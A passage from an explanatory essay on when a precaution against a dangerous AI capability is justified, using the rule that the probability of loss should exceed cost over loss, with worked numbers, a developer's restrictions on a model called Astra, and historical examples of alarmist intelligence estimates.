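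*p* > *C* / *L*

If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 50, the threshold is 2%. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. The probability to compare with the threshold is that of the loss itself. If a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and someone would use that ability to cause the loss in one case out of five, that probability is 2%.

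Under this rule, a company can reasonably act when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. But the phrase is a poor estimate, because it could describe a probability of 3% or 60%. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology similarly doesn't show how likely the company thought the ability was.

The probability should stay separate from the decision because different decisions need different thresholds. An evaluator who thinks a loss of 50 is 5% likely should support extra monitoring that costs 1 and would prevent the loss, because the threshold is 2%. The same evaluator should oppose cancelling the model if that costs 10, because the threshold is then 20%. If the evaluator wrote "likely" to make sure the monitoring happened, an official who took the word literally might cancel the model. Officials who had already allowed for the severity of the loss would count it twice. Later evaluators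 would start from an inflated figure, and nobody could fairly score the original judgment.

### Does the rule reward alarm?

If a 2% chance of danger is enough to justify a precaution, someone who wants the precaution only has to persuade others that the danger is slightly possible. They can also lower the threshold by describing a bigger loss. The US Air Force stood to gain funding from high estimates of Soviet missiles, and an AI developer's rivals or critics may also have reasons to exaggerate what its model can do.

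The objection is partly right. Suppose there are 60 warnings, each of a 3% chance of losing 50, and a precaution costing 1 would prevent each loss. If the 3% estimates are accurate, the precautions cost 60 in total and prevent an expected loss of 90. If the true probability is 0.5%, they still cost 60 but prevent an expected loss of only 15.

Checking warnings against outcomes would expose this kind of exaggeration only slowly. If each of the 60 warnings independently had a 3% chance of being right, there would still be a 16% chance that none came true. As Sherman Kent warned, frequent false alarms also make people less willing to listen, and *C* should include that harm.

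But the rule does not justify every response to a frightening claim. In 1958 a senator offered President Eisenhower unlimited money for an American nuclear-powered bomber after a magazine reported a Soviet one. The American bomber would have been expensive and would not have stopped a Soviet one, so the rule would not have justified building it even if the report had been true.

Developers also have a financial reason to play down dangers that would delay a release. Raising the threshold to discourage alarmists would make it easier for developers to ignore accurate warnings. It would be better to have someone other than the evaluator estimate the costs and losses, and to take temporary precautions during further tests. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August allowed time for tests that could have shown the restrictions were unnecessary.
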